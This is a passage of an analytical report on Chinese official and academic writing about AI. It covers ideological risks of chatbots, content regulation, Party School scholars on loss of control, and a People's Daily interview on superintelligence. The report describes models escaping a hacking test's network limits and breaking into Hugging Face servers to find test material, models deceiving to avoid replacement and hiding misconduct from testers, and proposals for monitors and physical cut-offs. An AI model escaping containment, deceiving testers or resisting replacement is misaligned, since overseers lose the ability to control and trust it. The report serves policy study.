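Developers train a language model to predict which words are likely to follow others in large amounts of text. If much of the training text about China comes from foreign newspapers, the model will tend to describe China as they do, even if nobody instructs it to. According to China Media Project, a professor from the Chinese Academy of Engineering warned the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, about Western values in AI output. The problem also affects Chinese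 chatbots, because developers trained many of them on Western data.

In July 2026 Guangming Online published *人工智能当有四重“文心”* ("AI should have a fourfold 'literary mind'"), which compares Western models trained mainly on English to an "invisible road roller" that flattens the diversity of civilisations. The essay gives no example of a culture harmed in this way.

*ChatGPT的涉华话语构建* ("How ChatGPT constructs China"), published in a South China Normal University journal, analyses ChatGPT's replies to keywords connected with "socialism with Chinese characteristics". The researchers found negative accounts of China built around authoritarianism, human rights, and threats and conflict. They also found that ChatGPT often reported other people's opinions, or stated opinions without a source, and tended to set out both sides before summing up. In their view, these patterns made the answers more persuasive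 and hid a Western position.

The replies may well have differed from the official line. But the researchers treat the balanced form of an answer as a disguise for bias, and they would presumably have called a one-sided answer biased too, so it is hard to see what answer they would have accepted as unbiased. An analysis of replies also cannot separate the effect of the training text from the effect of OpenAI's later training on people's ratings of the model's answers.

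Zeiger (2023) describes an experiment that gives better evidence about data. Researchers trained one algorithm on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia, and another on Wikipedia, and had them score headlines. The Baike version gave positive scores to headlines with the words "surveillance", "social control" and "CCP", while the Wikipedia version did the same for headlines with "election", "freedom" and "democracy". This supports the claim that training text carries values, but the claim applies equally to Chinese text. A company that replaced its foreign data with domestic data would change the model's leanings without making it neutral.

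### Answers that replace official sources

Even a chatbot that always followed the Party line could take readers away from the Party's newspapers. *在智能时代，做好“看不见的传播”* ("Doing 'invisible communication' well in the intelligent age"), a speech that People's Daily Online published on 21 November 2026, quotes a new saying, 遇事不决问AI ("when in doubt, ask AI"). The speaker observed that search engines and news platforms still work, but that the way the public finds knowledge is changing.

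The saying is evidence of a habit of asking chatbots, but it does not show that people who ask them believe anything different from people who read People's Daily. A chatbot may also take its answer from People's Daily, so the newspaper could still influence people who no longer visit it.

The Party has tried to exploit generative AI. China Media Project's *The Party in the Machine* (2024) describes Easy Write (写易), a writing tool from People's Daily for state media staff and government employees. It draws only on sources that the Party has vetted, and users can choose material from the newspaper's archives. The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* describes another system, linked to the Cyberspace Administration, whose seven databases include one on Xi Jinping Thought. These tools could make official writing more uniform, but they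 do less to win back students who prefer general-purpose chatbots.

Kong Dechen and Hou Yong (2024), of Jiangnan University's school of Marxism, argue in *生成式人工智能的意识形态治理* ("Governing ideology with generative AI") that the technology can give ideological work more depth, precision and even "warmth". They also fear that biased algorithms and manipulated opinion could weaken the official message. Party leaders also appear to see both benefits and risks. According to The Common Sense's *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems*, a Politburo meeting discussed using AI to monitor public opinion and flag undesirable trends, and Study Times followed with an article on the ideological framework.

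### Personalised persuasion

Unlike a newspaper editorial, a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person and keep talking until that person agrees. In a June commentary in Workers' Daily, *当心被AI的“甜言蜜语”牵着走* ("Don't let AI's sweet talk lead you by the nose"), Li Xiurong (2026) describes chatbots that praise flawed statements and gently go along with extreme ideas. Li calls this "sycophantic alignment" (谄媚性对齐) and says developers train AI to please because they want people to use it.

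Chatbots often flatter their users, but this fits poorly with a theory of foreign infiltration. A chatbot that agrees with every user would confirm a dissident's doubts and a Party member's loyalty alike, and would change few minds.

Li Jiahong, Huang Jia and Gu Juxian (2024), of the National University of Defense Technology, describe subtler methods in *自然语言处理中的价值观渗透问题* ("The infiltration of values in natural language processing"). One is 自主示弱, "showing weakness of its own accord". A chatbot that apologises and admits its limits may well lower a reader's guard. Their study is descriptive and does not measure how often the method works.

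In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The impact of generative AI on international security"), Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025) argue that generative AI makes cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to influence what people in another country think, more effective. They reason that it can produce many messages quickly and keep changing them faster than human writers could. This will make campaigns cheaper but not necessarily more persuasive, since readers who see so many messages may believe none of them.

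### Fabricated images and speech

Fabrication does not depend on foreign values, since a Chinese prankster can use a Chinese model to invent a convincing speech by a Chinese official. According to a 2026 article in the magazine 数字经济 ("Digital Economy"), speech software copies a person's intonation, breathing and changes of mood, and video software matches lips and expressions to the words within milliseconds. The article also warns of a loop in which invented stories become training data for the next model, which then repeats them as fact.

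*文生视频模型的意识形态风险及其防范化解之策* ("Ideological risks of text-to-video models and how to prevent them") extends the concern to programs that generate video from written descriptions. It describes risks to political direction, values and the guidance of public opinion. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong (2024) of Huaqiao University predict in *“再塑造”与“高风险”* ("'Reshaping' and 'high risk'") that generative AI will make ideological erosion harder to defend against and give capital more influence over opinion.

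The technique certainly works. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor, writes in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026) ("Cybersecurity law to protect the healthy development of AI") that criminals already use false faces and voices for telephone and online fraud. Guangming Daily published the essay, and Qiushi's website reprinted it on 26 September. But losing money to fraud, and perhaps some trust in video, is different from losing faith in socialism.

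### Dependence on foreign models

In *A Reshaped World*, scholars at Huaqiao University argued after ChatGPT's launch that the countries leading AI research would gain power to set standards and control information. *ChatGPT在高校思想政治教育中的价值、风险与应对* (2024) ("ChatGPT in university political education") goes further and warns that Western countries might use ChatGPT for hostile propaganda aimed at students. It recommends AI products with China's own intellectual property and "discourse system". Neither argument depends on current answers being slanted, because a foreign company could change its model at any time and its Chinese users would have no say.

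Party outlets now discuss dependence more as a matter of access and rules. On 4 November 2026 the Qiushi website published a commentary in its own name, *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* ("Build a global open-source AI ecosystem together"). It criticises expensive closed models and companies that write broad regional restrictions into their user agreements. This complaint is almost the opposite of the fear of infiltration, since a chatbot can hardly influence people who are barred from using it. The commentary also cites figures from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, to show that Chinese models have ranked near the top worldwide in 2026. Those figures suggest that China depends less on foreign chatbots than earlier writers feared. Yang Jianlei finds the remaining dependence in the underlying technology, specifically high-end training chips and deep learning frameworks led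 by foreign companies.

The argument over values also extends to international AI governance. Jiang Yong (2026), who teaches Marxism at Nanjing Normal University, warns in Guangming Daily's *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴* ("The ethical meaning of AI governance") against countries that impose their values by presenting them as technical standards. On 26 November People's Daily printed *用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能价值观* ("Shape AI's values with the common values of humanity"), whose title comes from Xi's July speech. The common values include democracy and freedom, which the Party School researcher had treated as Western exports. The People's Daily essay explains democracy largely as a greater voice for developing countries in AI governance, so the dispute is more about who defines such words than about which words an AI should use.

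### The rules and the tests

In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration addressed this concern in a draft rule. Zeiger reports that the draft required AI content to "embody core socialist values", a reference to 12 values that the Party set out in 2012. The government kept the reference to those values in the interim measures on generative AI services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) that it issued that summer. Zou reads the measures as giving equal weight to development and security.

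Officials then needed a way to check models, and the national cybersecurity standards committee published *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* ("Basic security requirements for generative AI services") as a technical document on 29 February 2024. A full national standard whose title includes the same phrase, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It sets requirements for training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. One annex lists the main risks in training data and generated content, and another suggests assessment methods. Both annexes are informative (资料性), so they guide assessors without adding binding requirements.

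The standard thus covers checks on data before training and on answers afterwards. The first address the fear of foreign values, and the second can catch forbidden statements whatever their origin. Neither would show whether permitted answers slowly change a reader's outlook, the main worry of scholars who write about "infiltration".

Other rules deal with fabrication and flattery. Measures on labelling require AI-generated content to carry a visible mark and a hidden one in the file. Zou admits that tools for removing the marks are also improving. Li Xiurong mentions draft rules from late 2025 on AI that imitates a human companion, the first to systematically regulate emotional interaction. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes an article calling for AI risk monitoring and safety supervision.

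In early December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security said that filing a model with the authorities (备案) was an entry procedure, not proof of safety, according to the business news outlet Yicai. A company that builds a public service on someone else's filed model must register and assess its own service. The bureau also asked companies to recognise and block high-risk requests, and to check what users want when they ask about sensitive subjects.

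### Where this differs from loss of control

All these rules address what a system says and who shaped it. Loss of control is a separate problem, in which a system acts against the wishes of its operators. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a model could reproduce Party doctrine perfectly and still resist being switched off.

Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, makes a similar distinction in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Build a safe and controllable system for AI development faster"), a People's Daily essay that Qiushi's website reprinted on 1 December 2026. He classes invented facts, misuse of data and deepfakes as inherent and application risks. He classes harm to public safety from systems out of control (系统失控) as a secondary risk (衍生风险), along with deliberate misuse. AI safety researchers would probably call loss of control inherent, because it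 can start with a goal inside the system. Zhang's grouping shows that at least one senior academic associated the inherent risks Xi spoke of in July first with chatbots inventing facts.

An AI that persuades people on its own initiative seems to belong to both categories, so it helps to separate a few cases.

| Case | Threat to official ideology | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign chatbot repeats a Western newspaper's view of China | Yes | No, it works as its makers intended |
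| A foreign agency has a model write propaganda for Chinese readers | Yes | No, it obeys its operator |
| An AI agent talks its engineers out of switching it off | No | Yes |
| A Chinese chatbot starts urging users to distrust the Party, and its developer cannot stop it | Yes | Yes |

An AI agent can act on its own initiative while remaining under its owner's control. If told to win support for a policy, it may decide by itself whom to approach and what to write, but its owner can still stop it. Persuasion matters to both risks because an AI could use the same skill on the public or on its own operators. In a November 2026 essay, Qing Yuan warns about autonomous systems and also raises cognitive manipulation.

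Chinese authors blur the line partly because the word "control" leaves open whose control they mean. OpenAI may have full control of ChatGPT while the Party has none, so a propaganda official could truthfully describe its answers as out of control. Jiang Yong warns that AI may become a new factor in "worsening injustice and 失控 [loss of control]", but his essay calls AI a tool with no purposes of its own, so he probably means disorder in society. Guo Jianan (2026), in *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险* ("Content safety risks of generative AI"), writes of the "uncontrollability" (不可控性) of how models generate text. Nobody can predict every sentence a model will write, even if the model follows every instruction.

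### What kind of AI do these authors expect?

To threaten official ideology, an AI system needs many users, some of whom believe its output. The 2022 version of ChatGPT met these conditions, although it could not have run a company or carried out research. People can start a rumour with even a crude image generator. Tang Aijun was worried about new technology before such chatbots existed.

Some writers make large claims about AI's capability. *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能诱发意识形态风险的机制、逻辑与治理* (2024) ("How generative AI such as ChatGPT gives rise to ideological risk") opens by declaring that ChatGPT has already taken AI from weak AI to strong AI. The risks it then describes are endless entertainment, the worship of digital goods and "digital colonisation", all of which an ordinary video app could cause. Liu Weibing sees DeepSeek, the Chinese model that became popular in early 2025, as moving towards AGI.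 His argument about ideology does not depend on this, because he traces the ideology to people and denies that the machine has a mind.

More capable AI would make some of these dangers worse, since a system that understood a reader well could choose more persuasive arguments. But even an official who expected no further progress in AI would have reason to want filters, labels and approved training data. The content rules are therefore poor evidence that anyone in the Party expects general AI or superintelligence.

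## Central Party School scholars on strong AI and loss of control

In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee the safety of AI, which went beyond filtering what chatbots write, but they did not explain which dangers they had in mind. Weng Chunlu and Zhai Yun of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, have since written about AI that acts without waiting for instructions. Neither mentions the 2024 decision, and only Weng imagines AI escaping human control.

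### The Third Plenum decision and its study guide

The call came from the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting on 15–18 July 2024. The Party holds a third plenum about once every five years to set economic and social policy. In its decision, a leaders' text, the committee asked for a 人工智能安全监管制度. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates this as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official English translation is "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, notes that translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security" rather than "safety".

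The clause's position is a better clue to its meaning than its wording. It appears in a subsection on public security, right after cybersecurity, which follows disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Sheehan infers that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to an epidemic or an industrial disaster. He rules out the content of chatbots' answers, which the leaders covered briefly in another section.

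The Party then published study material to explain the decision to officials. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in a talk, *AI Policy in China*, that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited it. *Is Xi an AI doomer?*, a 2024 article in The Economist, describes a study guide, apparently the same one. In the magazine's translation, the guide says China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". It also says that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind", that AI must always be controllable, and that regulators should act before harm occurs. The Economist called the plenum Xi's clearest signal yet that he took seriously the fears of "doomers", a slang term for people who think AI could destroy humanity.

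The line about growth is weak support for that conclusion, because it concerns how China should develop and not what AI might do. A year later, at a meeting in August 2025, the Politburo used almost the same words about development in general, saying that it must not come at the cost of safety (发展不能以牺牲安全为代价; quoted in a theory article in People's Daily, 2025). The line about the fate of mankind is stronger support, but someone who only expects AI to determine which countries grow rich could agree with it.

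Other explanations of the decision differ in how far they address extreme risks. Sheehan found that an official explainer listed risks to jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but left out the extreme risks that worry many AI scientists. A later opinion article in People's Daily came closer to addressing them by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and control over general-purpose large models. Ng adds that the study material praises the European Union's AI legislation and the international AI safety summits. China had signed a declaration about the risks of the most advanced systems at the first of those summits, in Britain in 2023, so the drafters presumably knew of these risks.

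The clause asked for oversight without naming the danger, and this vagueness may have been useful because both sides of a dispute within the government could find support in it. In 2024, according to The Economist, the industry ministry wanted researchers to test models for threats to humans, while most security officials saw falling behind America as the bigger danger. Such disputes pushed a national AI law off that year's agenda.

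Zhang and Li (2025), in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, present regulation partly as a way to remove institutional obstacles and release new sources of growth. Their approach is closer to the literature on productive forces than to fears of losing control of AI. They want the government to lead, with help from markets and communities. Both work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' institute of industrial economics, and Beijing Normal University's journal published their article under a heading for studies of the plenum.

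### Weng Chunlu's AI "Chernobyl"

Weng (2025) gives a much darker account in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*. Weng was a doctoral student in the Party School's department of politics and law, and his article appeared in the journal China Soft Science (中国软科学). He asks how to prevent an AI accident comparable to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. He starts from the sociological idea that modernisation is "reflexive" (自反性), meaning that progress produces dangers that then hold it back. Weng thinks AI could do this, as nuclear power did.

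The numbers in Weng's title refer to stages. He argues that governments usually handle a risk in two stages, watching it develop (the "process") and choosing measures against the harm they expect (the "result"). Weng adds one stage before these and one after. Regulators should first study what is causing the risk, because AI fails in distinctive ways, and after an accident they should keep tracking the harm, which may affect later generations.

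Weng traces the danger to two features of AI. First, AI reaches conclusions differently from people. After studying millions of cases, a diagnostic system may treat a rare symptom as decisive, and the doctor can't tell why. People who depend on such systems will waver between obeying them blindly and distrusting them. Second, automated decisions are hard to reverse. A self-driving car can detect a pedestrian, plan a path and brake within a tenth of a second, too fast for a human to step in. A small error can then grow, because the system may learn to repeat it or several systems may interact in ways that nobody could have predicted from one of them.

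These examples are accidents, and a car that misreads a road sign isn't pursuing aims of its own. In Weng's worst case, by contrast, AI breaks through human control and brings down society's values, science and technology, and social order together. He never explains how a misread sign would lead to this collapse. He comes closest to describing a mechanism in his survey of earlier research, where he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that AI past a critical threshold would improve itself faster than people could control it. Weng calls this 智能爆炸 (intelligence explosion), so the idea appeared under a Party School byline well over a year before Qing Yuan's essay.

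Weng does not use the term "strong AI", and his own mention of "super AI" (超级AI) is brief. He says such a system might one day decrypt and abuse the faces and medical data that companies are collecting now, but he gives no date for this or for a loss of control. The article's only timescale is for jobs. Weng thinks AI is very likely to break up the existing structure of human labour within a hundred years, a cautious estimate compared with that of Pan Yigang, the Zhejiang planner, who expected upheaval within ten.

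Weng tells planners to treat the worst case as certain rather than as a small probability, but this is a rule for design, not a prediction that the worst case will happen.

His remedies are unusually specific:

- Monitors would track how an AI system reaches its decisions, as well as what it produces.
- Developers would build in an ethics check that the system cannot bypass.
- Important systems would have a physical cut-off, separate from the software, that works like a circuit breaker.
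- Models able to write code would count as high-risk and undergo a "cognitive audit" every month.
- Owners of robots that can act physically would pay a deposit in proportion to the damage the machines could do.
- Any region that detected an extreme risk could force a freeze on certain functions of similar systems worldwide.
- Developers would be responsible for extreme failures for life.

The physical cut-off is the most convincing proposal because it doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation, although it wouldn't reach a copy running somewhere else. The ethics check does depend on that cooperation, and Weng doesn't explain how engineers could stop a system clever enough to escape control from bypassing it. Nearly every leading model now writes code, so his high-risk category would cover most of the industry. The worldwide freeze looks least practical, because China and the United States would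 each have to let the other switch off parts of its AI, and nobody can freeze a model whose files thousands of people have already downloaded.

More modestly, he wants cities to keep a simple offline version of any AI that runs their water or electricity, so that basic services survive if the main system fails. This would help whether the cause was a software fault, a hacker or an AI resisting human control.

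Weng ends by proposing a profession similar to the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, who plan humanity's defence entirely in their heads because the enemy can observe everything else. Its members would work in critical fields and live cut off from AI so that it could never learn how they think. They would be humanity's last "weapon" against it. Weng concedes that this sounds like science fiction.

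A student's article in an academic journal carries only its author's authority. But this one was part of a major project on national security law under the state's National Social Science Fund, so the subject was evidently acceptable. Weng cites Bostrom, Marx and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, but not Xi or the Third Plenum.

### Zhai Yun's "intelligent partner"

Zhai (2026), *在“全球合作的交响”中推动人工智能发展* ("Advance AI in a 'symphony of global cooperation'"), is much less technical and far more official in tone, and quotes Xi four times. Zhai Yun is a researcher in the school's department of governance and in its centre for Xi Jinping Thought. The essay appeared in Guangming Daily on 4 August, 18 days after Xi's speech in Shanghai. Its title comes from Xi's remark that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo.

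Zhai argues that AI is becoming humanity's "intelligent partner" (智能伙伴) and that countries must therefore govern it together. In Zhai's account, earlier tools extended people's muscles, while AI extends their minds. AI has also grown from an assistant that answers one question at a time into a "digital labour force" that carries out tasks, and it is moving from computers into the physical world. Xi had called AI a trusted tool. Zhai calls it a trusted partner, though the essay's examples are ordinary: factories that adjust to new orders, traffic lights that respond to congestion, and software that drafts documents for civil servants. The partner Zhai describes can share complicated work with people, but need not be conscious or have aims of its own.

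Zhai writes that the risks cross borders because data, open-source models and online platforms do. A model that invents facts or reasons badly can mislead hospitals, banks and transport systems. Deepfakes spread through social media and disturb public order abroad. Hackers can steal a model or leak its data, harming many organisations that depend on it.

Zhai then writes that once an agent has access to accounts, software and physical devices, a mistaken instruction can become a chain of operations, which magnifies the risks of malicious use and of "autonomous action" (自主行动). For instance, an agent that manages a company's payments might misread one invoice and pay a hundred suppliers twice before anyone checks. People could realistically lose control of a system this way even without superintelligence. Zhai gives this risk one sentence and does not discuss what an agent might do to avoid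 correction.

Later Zhai warns against placing technology above people and against tools coming to dominate them (工具反过来支配人). The sentence is about human dignity and rights, though readers who know the literature on AI risk might take it to mean a machine takeover. Marxists have long used such language for workers who have to keep pace with a machine. Zhai does not mention strong AI, general AI or superintelligence, and gives no timescale.

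Zhai wants governments to work together to trace the sources of risks, assess them and respond to emergencies, under a minimum set of common rules on data, transparency, responsibility and human supervision. Each country classifies and tests risks differently, so companies repeat tests for every market and governments struggle to share evidence after an accident. These measures suit faulty models and deepfakes. Common tests could also help with an AI that resists control, but only if they were designed to detect that resistance.

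Wang Ke, the Party School scholar who feared that AI might create a "useless class", is closer to Zhai than to Weng.

### Four meanings of loss of control

Weng and Zhai can disagree so widely partly because Chinese writers have no agreed definition of the danger. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no definition of 失控 (loss of control) for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two aspects of the word's everyday meaning: a thing may stop working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. Either can happen without the other. A drone with a broken rudder no longer follows its route, while a drone whose operator has lost the radio link may still follow its route perfectly.

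The term "loss of control" does not identify a cause. Writing about AI commonly describes four: technical failure, misuse by people, disruption of society, and an AI that acts against human aims. The table sorts five texts by the dangers they discuss. Three are by Party School authors. The other two are from official media and are included for comparison: a July 2026 commentary by Zhong Yan on Qiushi's website, and the November essay by Ai Zhiqiang and Zhu Lingling in Guangming Daily on closing the digital divide.

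| Danger | Party School authors | Other authors | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Weng, Zhai | None | 2 |
| Misuse | Weng, Zhai | Zhong Yan | 3 |
| Social disruption | Wang Ke, Weng, Zhai | Ai and Zhu | 4 |
| AI acting against human aims | Weng; Zhai in passing | Zhong Yan | 3 |

The five texts came from searches for public writing on AI risk, not from a review of every issue of Study Times or the school's journals. None is by an author from a provincial Party school, and none is a Study Times article on strong AI or loss of control. The Study Times essays by Ding Xiaoqin and Li Chunyan are about growth and propaganda. The counts therefore show that the school's scholars use all four meanings, but not how common each one is among them.

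The scholars' use of the word 失控 (loss of control) doesn't follow the pattern in the table. Zhai never uses it, even for agents that act on their own. Ai and Zhu use it loosely, for harm to society. They worry that algorithms narrow what people know and weaken their ability to think, and that poorer countries will fall further behind. Weng and Zhong Yan use it for AI that escapes limits set by people. A search for the word would therefore find Ai and Zhu but miss Zhai, although Zhai's sentence on autonomous agents is closer to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control.

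Zhong Yan gives the clearest example of the fourth meaning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. The testers had relaxed the models' safeguards but blocked their direct access to the internet. The models found a flaw that let them get online, then broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for material about the test. Zhong Yan compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

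The models were pursuing a high score, which their testers also wanted, and were not trying to cause harm. Zhong Yan concludes that a task can be unsafe even if every sentence the AI produces is safe, because hundreds of small steps can add up to a course of action its designers did not foresee. Weng worried about small errors that grow, but in this case each step may have worked as the model intended, and monitoring only for mistakes would have missed it. The incident also shows a limit of Weng's physical cut-off, which would have had to take effect before the models reached another company's machines.

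### Did the scholars lead or follow?

Weng's article came out a year before the Shanghai speech, but officials had used much of the relevant language even earlier. The article is therefore weak evidence that Party School scholars anticipated Xi's language on loss of control, or that their essays might be a guide to what the leaders will say next.

| Date | Source | Language or proposal |
|---|---|---|
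| September 2021 | Expert committee of the science ministry | AI "always under human control" |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | The same principle |
| February 2024 | Technical document on generative AI | Deception, self-replication and self-modification as long-term risks |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum | AI safety oversight |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
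| June 2025 | Weng | AI breaks through human control |
| January 2026 | Xi, to Party officials | AI must not "spiral out of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi, in Shanghai | Measures to prevent loss of control |
| August 2026 | Zhai | Autonomous action by agents |

Scholars did lead in one case, but they were outside the Party School. Sheehan shows that the principle of human control appeared in the science ministry committee's ethical norms two years before Xi adopted it. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, is a professor of technology policy. In the same year Wen Gao, a computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on general AI that could improve itself until it far surpassed people. Gao and his co-authors thought the result would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures. The leaders had heard earlier from experts with more technical knowledge than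 Weng.

The standards committee also raised such risks before he did. Ng points out that in its February 2024 document on generative AI, the committee asked companies to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or modifies itself, but set no concrete tests for these risks. Later that year it published a safety framework that discussed AI becoming uncontrollable in the future.

Weng submitted his article on 9 April 2025, 16 days before the Politburo's study session on AI, and revised it in late May. His plan for continuous monitoring resembles the session's call for monitoring and early warning, which AI Safety in China describes as one of the most specific statements on AI safety in a high-level document up to then. His first draft can't have responded to the session, and there is no sign that the Politburo knew of a student's unpublished paper, so both probably drew on ideas already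 common among experts. Weng also calls slow, visible dangers "grey rhinos", an image that, according to MIRI, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had used about reckless competition in AI at Davos in January 2025.

In January 2026, before his July speech in Shanghai, Xi told Party officials from across the country that AI was as transformative as the steam engine and must not "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Starting a comparison with the July speech would wrongly suggest that later writers were responding to a new idea.

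Zhai followed Xi on cooperation, inequality between countries and the role of the United Nations, but didn't go as far as Xi on loss of control. None of the four quotations comes from Xi's remarks on preventing it or on keeping AI under human control. This is most likely because Zhai was writing about cooperation, and a short newspaper essay can't cover a whole speech. Even so, Zhai, a researcher at the school's Xi Jinping Thought centre, evidently didn't feel obliged to repeat the point.

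Zhong Yan's commentary, published a week after the speech, repeats Xi's request for human control and uses 失控 ("loss of control") freely. But OpenAI disclosed the incident in the same month, and Zhong Yan, who blames it on America's market-led approach to regulation, might have written about it even if Xi had said nothing. With only one Party School text on risk from before the speech and one from after, and such a major disclosure between them, it is impossible to tell how much the speech itself changed.

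### What officials learn

The Third Plenum guide is the nearest thing to public teaching material on the subject. However, the published accounts of the guide give no cause for the danger and include nothing like Weng's self-improving AI or Zhong Yan's agents that break out of a test.

A second official guide to the plenum, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, treats AI as an industry. Publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and organisation departments compiled the guide, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, translated part of it. Its answer on new quality productive forces lists AI with quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials as a force that is changing industry. It advises local officials to respect local conditions and avoid creating a bubble.

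The Economist reported that AI risks and ways to control them became a subject of study sessions for Party leaders in 2024, and Xi gave his January 2026 warning at another such session. No Central Party School syllabus, textbook or lecture on strong AI or loss of control appears to be public. Weng's article shows that a student at the school could study whether AI could escape human control, but not that the school teaches this to officials who attend its courses.

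## Superintelligence in People's Daily and other central newspapers

On 9 January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, carried a page 7 interview that discussed superintelligence with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation who also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Other articles in the central press are mostly about existing AI and seldom include a view on whether it will surpass people.

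### The interview with Zeng Yi

The interviewer, People's Daily commentator Peng Fei, began by saying that people talk enthusiastically about general AI but have many misgivings about superintelligence (超级人工智能). Since October 2025, many scientists and public figures had signed a statement calling for a pause in its development. He asked Zeng why, and how general AI and superintelligence differ.

Zeng said in the interview that general AI usually means an information-processing tool that generalises well, approaches or reaches human intelligence, and has many uses. Superintelligence would exceed human intelligence in every respect, and people regard it as close to a living being. It would develop its own consciousness, and people would find much of its thinking hard to understand and even harder to control. The newspaper puts 它 ("it"), the Chinese pronoun for things and animals, in quotation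 marks whenever the pronoun refers to superintelligence, as if the word might not fit.

Zeng calls general AI a "tool", so he can discuss superintelligence without disputing the official view of the AI people use now. But he conflates how capable a system is with what kind of thing it is, and he doesn't explain why greater ability would make it conscious.

His evidence comes from existing systems. Researchers, whom he does not name, found that leading language models used deception to protect themselves when they faced replacement. He was more shocked that models deliberately hid their misconduct when they realised they were being tested. If general AI already behaves like this, he asked, what should people expect of superintelligence? Here he assumes that today's language models count as general AI. His evidence also weakens his own distinction, since one would not expect a tool to lie to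 avoid replacement.

Peng then presented the strongest argument for being relaxed about superintelligence. The argument is that every major technological revolution has changed society, that people ended up with the benefits and avoided the harm as the technology matured and governance caught up, and that superintelligence should be no different.

Zeng answered that superintelligence, unlike any earlier tool, might have independent cognition and exceed human intelligence. He said its risks would affect the whole of society, not just jobs, privacy or education. The core risks he named were loss of control (失控) and failed alignment, in which the system's goals don't match human values. Even a tiny mismatch could become catastrophic in a system powerful enough to act on it. A superintelligence would also inevitably learn bad human behaviour from the many examples in online data. Zeng concluded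 that governments must stop reacting to problems only after they appear. He assumes, without saying so, that reacting afterwards works only if the first failures are small enough to survive and learn from.

Zeng distinguishes between short-term and long-term risks when discussing remedies. For short-term risks such as leaked data and false information, developers can repeatedly attack a model, repair it and evaluate it again. The usual way of giving a model human values is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Zeng thinks this will probably fail with superintelligence. He doesn't say why, but one possible reason is that people would struggle to rate reasoning they cannot follow.

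His ideal is a superintelligence that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, rather than following rules that people "instil" (灌输). This is a surprising aim for People's Daily, because 灌输 is also the Party's word for political education, and because people would be trusting the machine's character more than their own control over it. The aim also conflicts with his evidence, because if models hide misconduct when they notice a test, testers would struggle to tell real altruism from feigned altruism.

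### The commentator's own words

In his last question, Peng gave his own opinion that countries and companies were all competing to be first in AI and that "some developed countries" had floored the accelerator (油门踩到底) in developing superintelligence. He had already called its governance an urgent subject. He did not say that these countries would succeed in building it, nor did he mention China's own laboratories.

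Zeng replied that nobody could calculate the harm of an AI "arms race". One country might create the first superintelligence alone, he said, but making it safe for everyone would require cooperation and an international body able to enforce decisions. He ended by saying it is better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush for quick results and lead humanity into irreversible danger. "Slightly" (稍稍) makes this much milder than the statement Peng had mentioned. Zeng did not propose a ban, a duration for the slowdown or a test for when to end it.

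Zeng had held such views for years, so Peng and his editors would have known roughly what answers to expect. In an interview with Shen Qiusha (2023) for the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao, Zeng explained why he had signed an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He thought the pause was necessary but too short, and said that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

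China Daily published English excerpts with a disclaimer about the views expressed, but left out much of this. It cut all of Peng's questions, so foreign readers did not see a People's Daily commentator accuse developed countries of racing. It also cut the research on models that deceive their testers and the statement that loss of control is a core risk.

Zeng's Chinese and English texts differ slightly on who has a special duty to prevent reckless development. In Chinese, he assigns it to "developed countries that hold advanced technology". China officially calls itself a developing country, so a Chinese reader could take this as a demand on the United States and its allies. In English, he assigns it to "countries with advanced AI technologies", which plainly include China.

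By the autumn the central press was discussing whether AI development should slow down because of incidents that had already happened. On 1 October People's Daily Online carried *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) ("Loss-of-control incidents are frequent; does AI development need to slow down?"), an article from Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. The article begins with OpenAI's decision to suspend training of its newest model after an agent exploited a flaw to bypass network restrictions and reach an outside chatbot.

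### Guangming Daily on "governable" general AI

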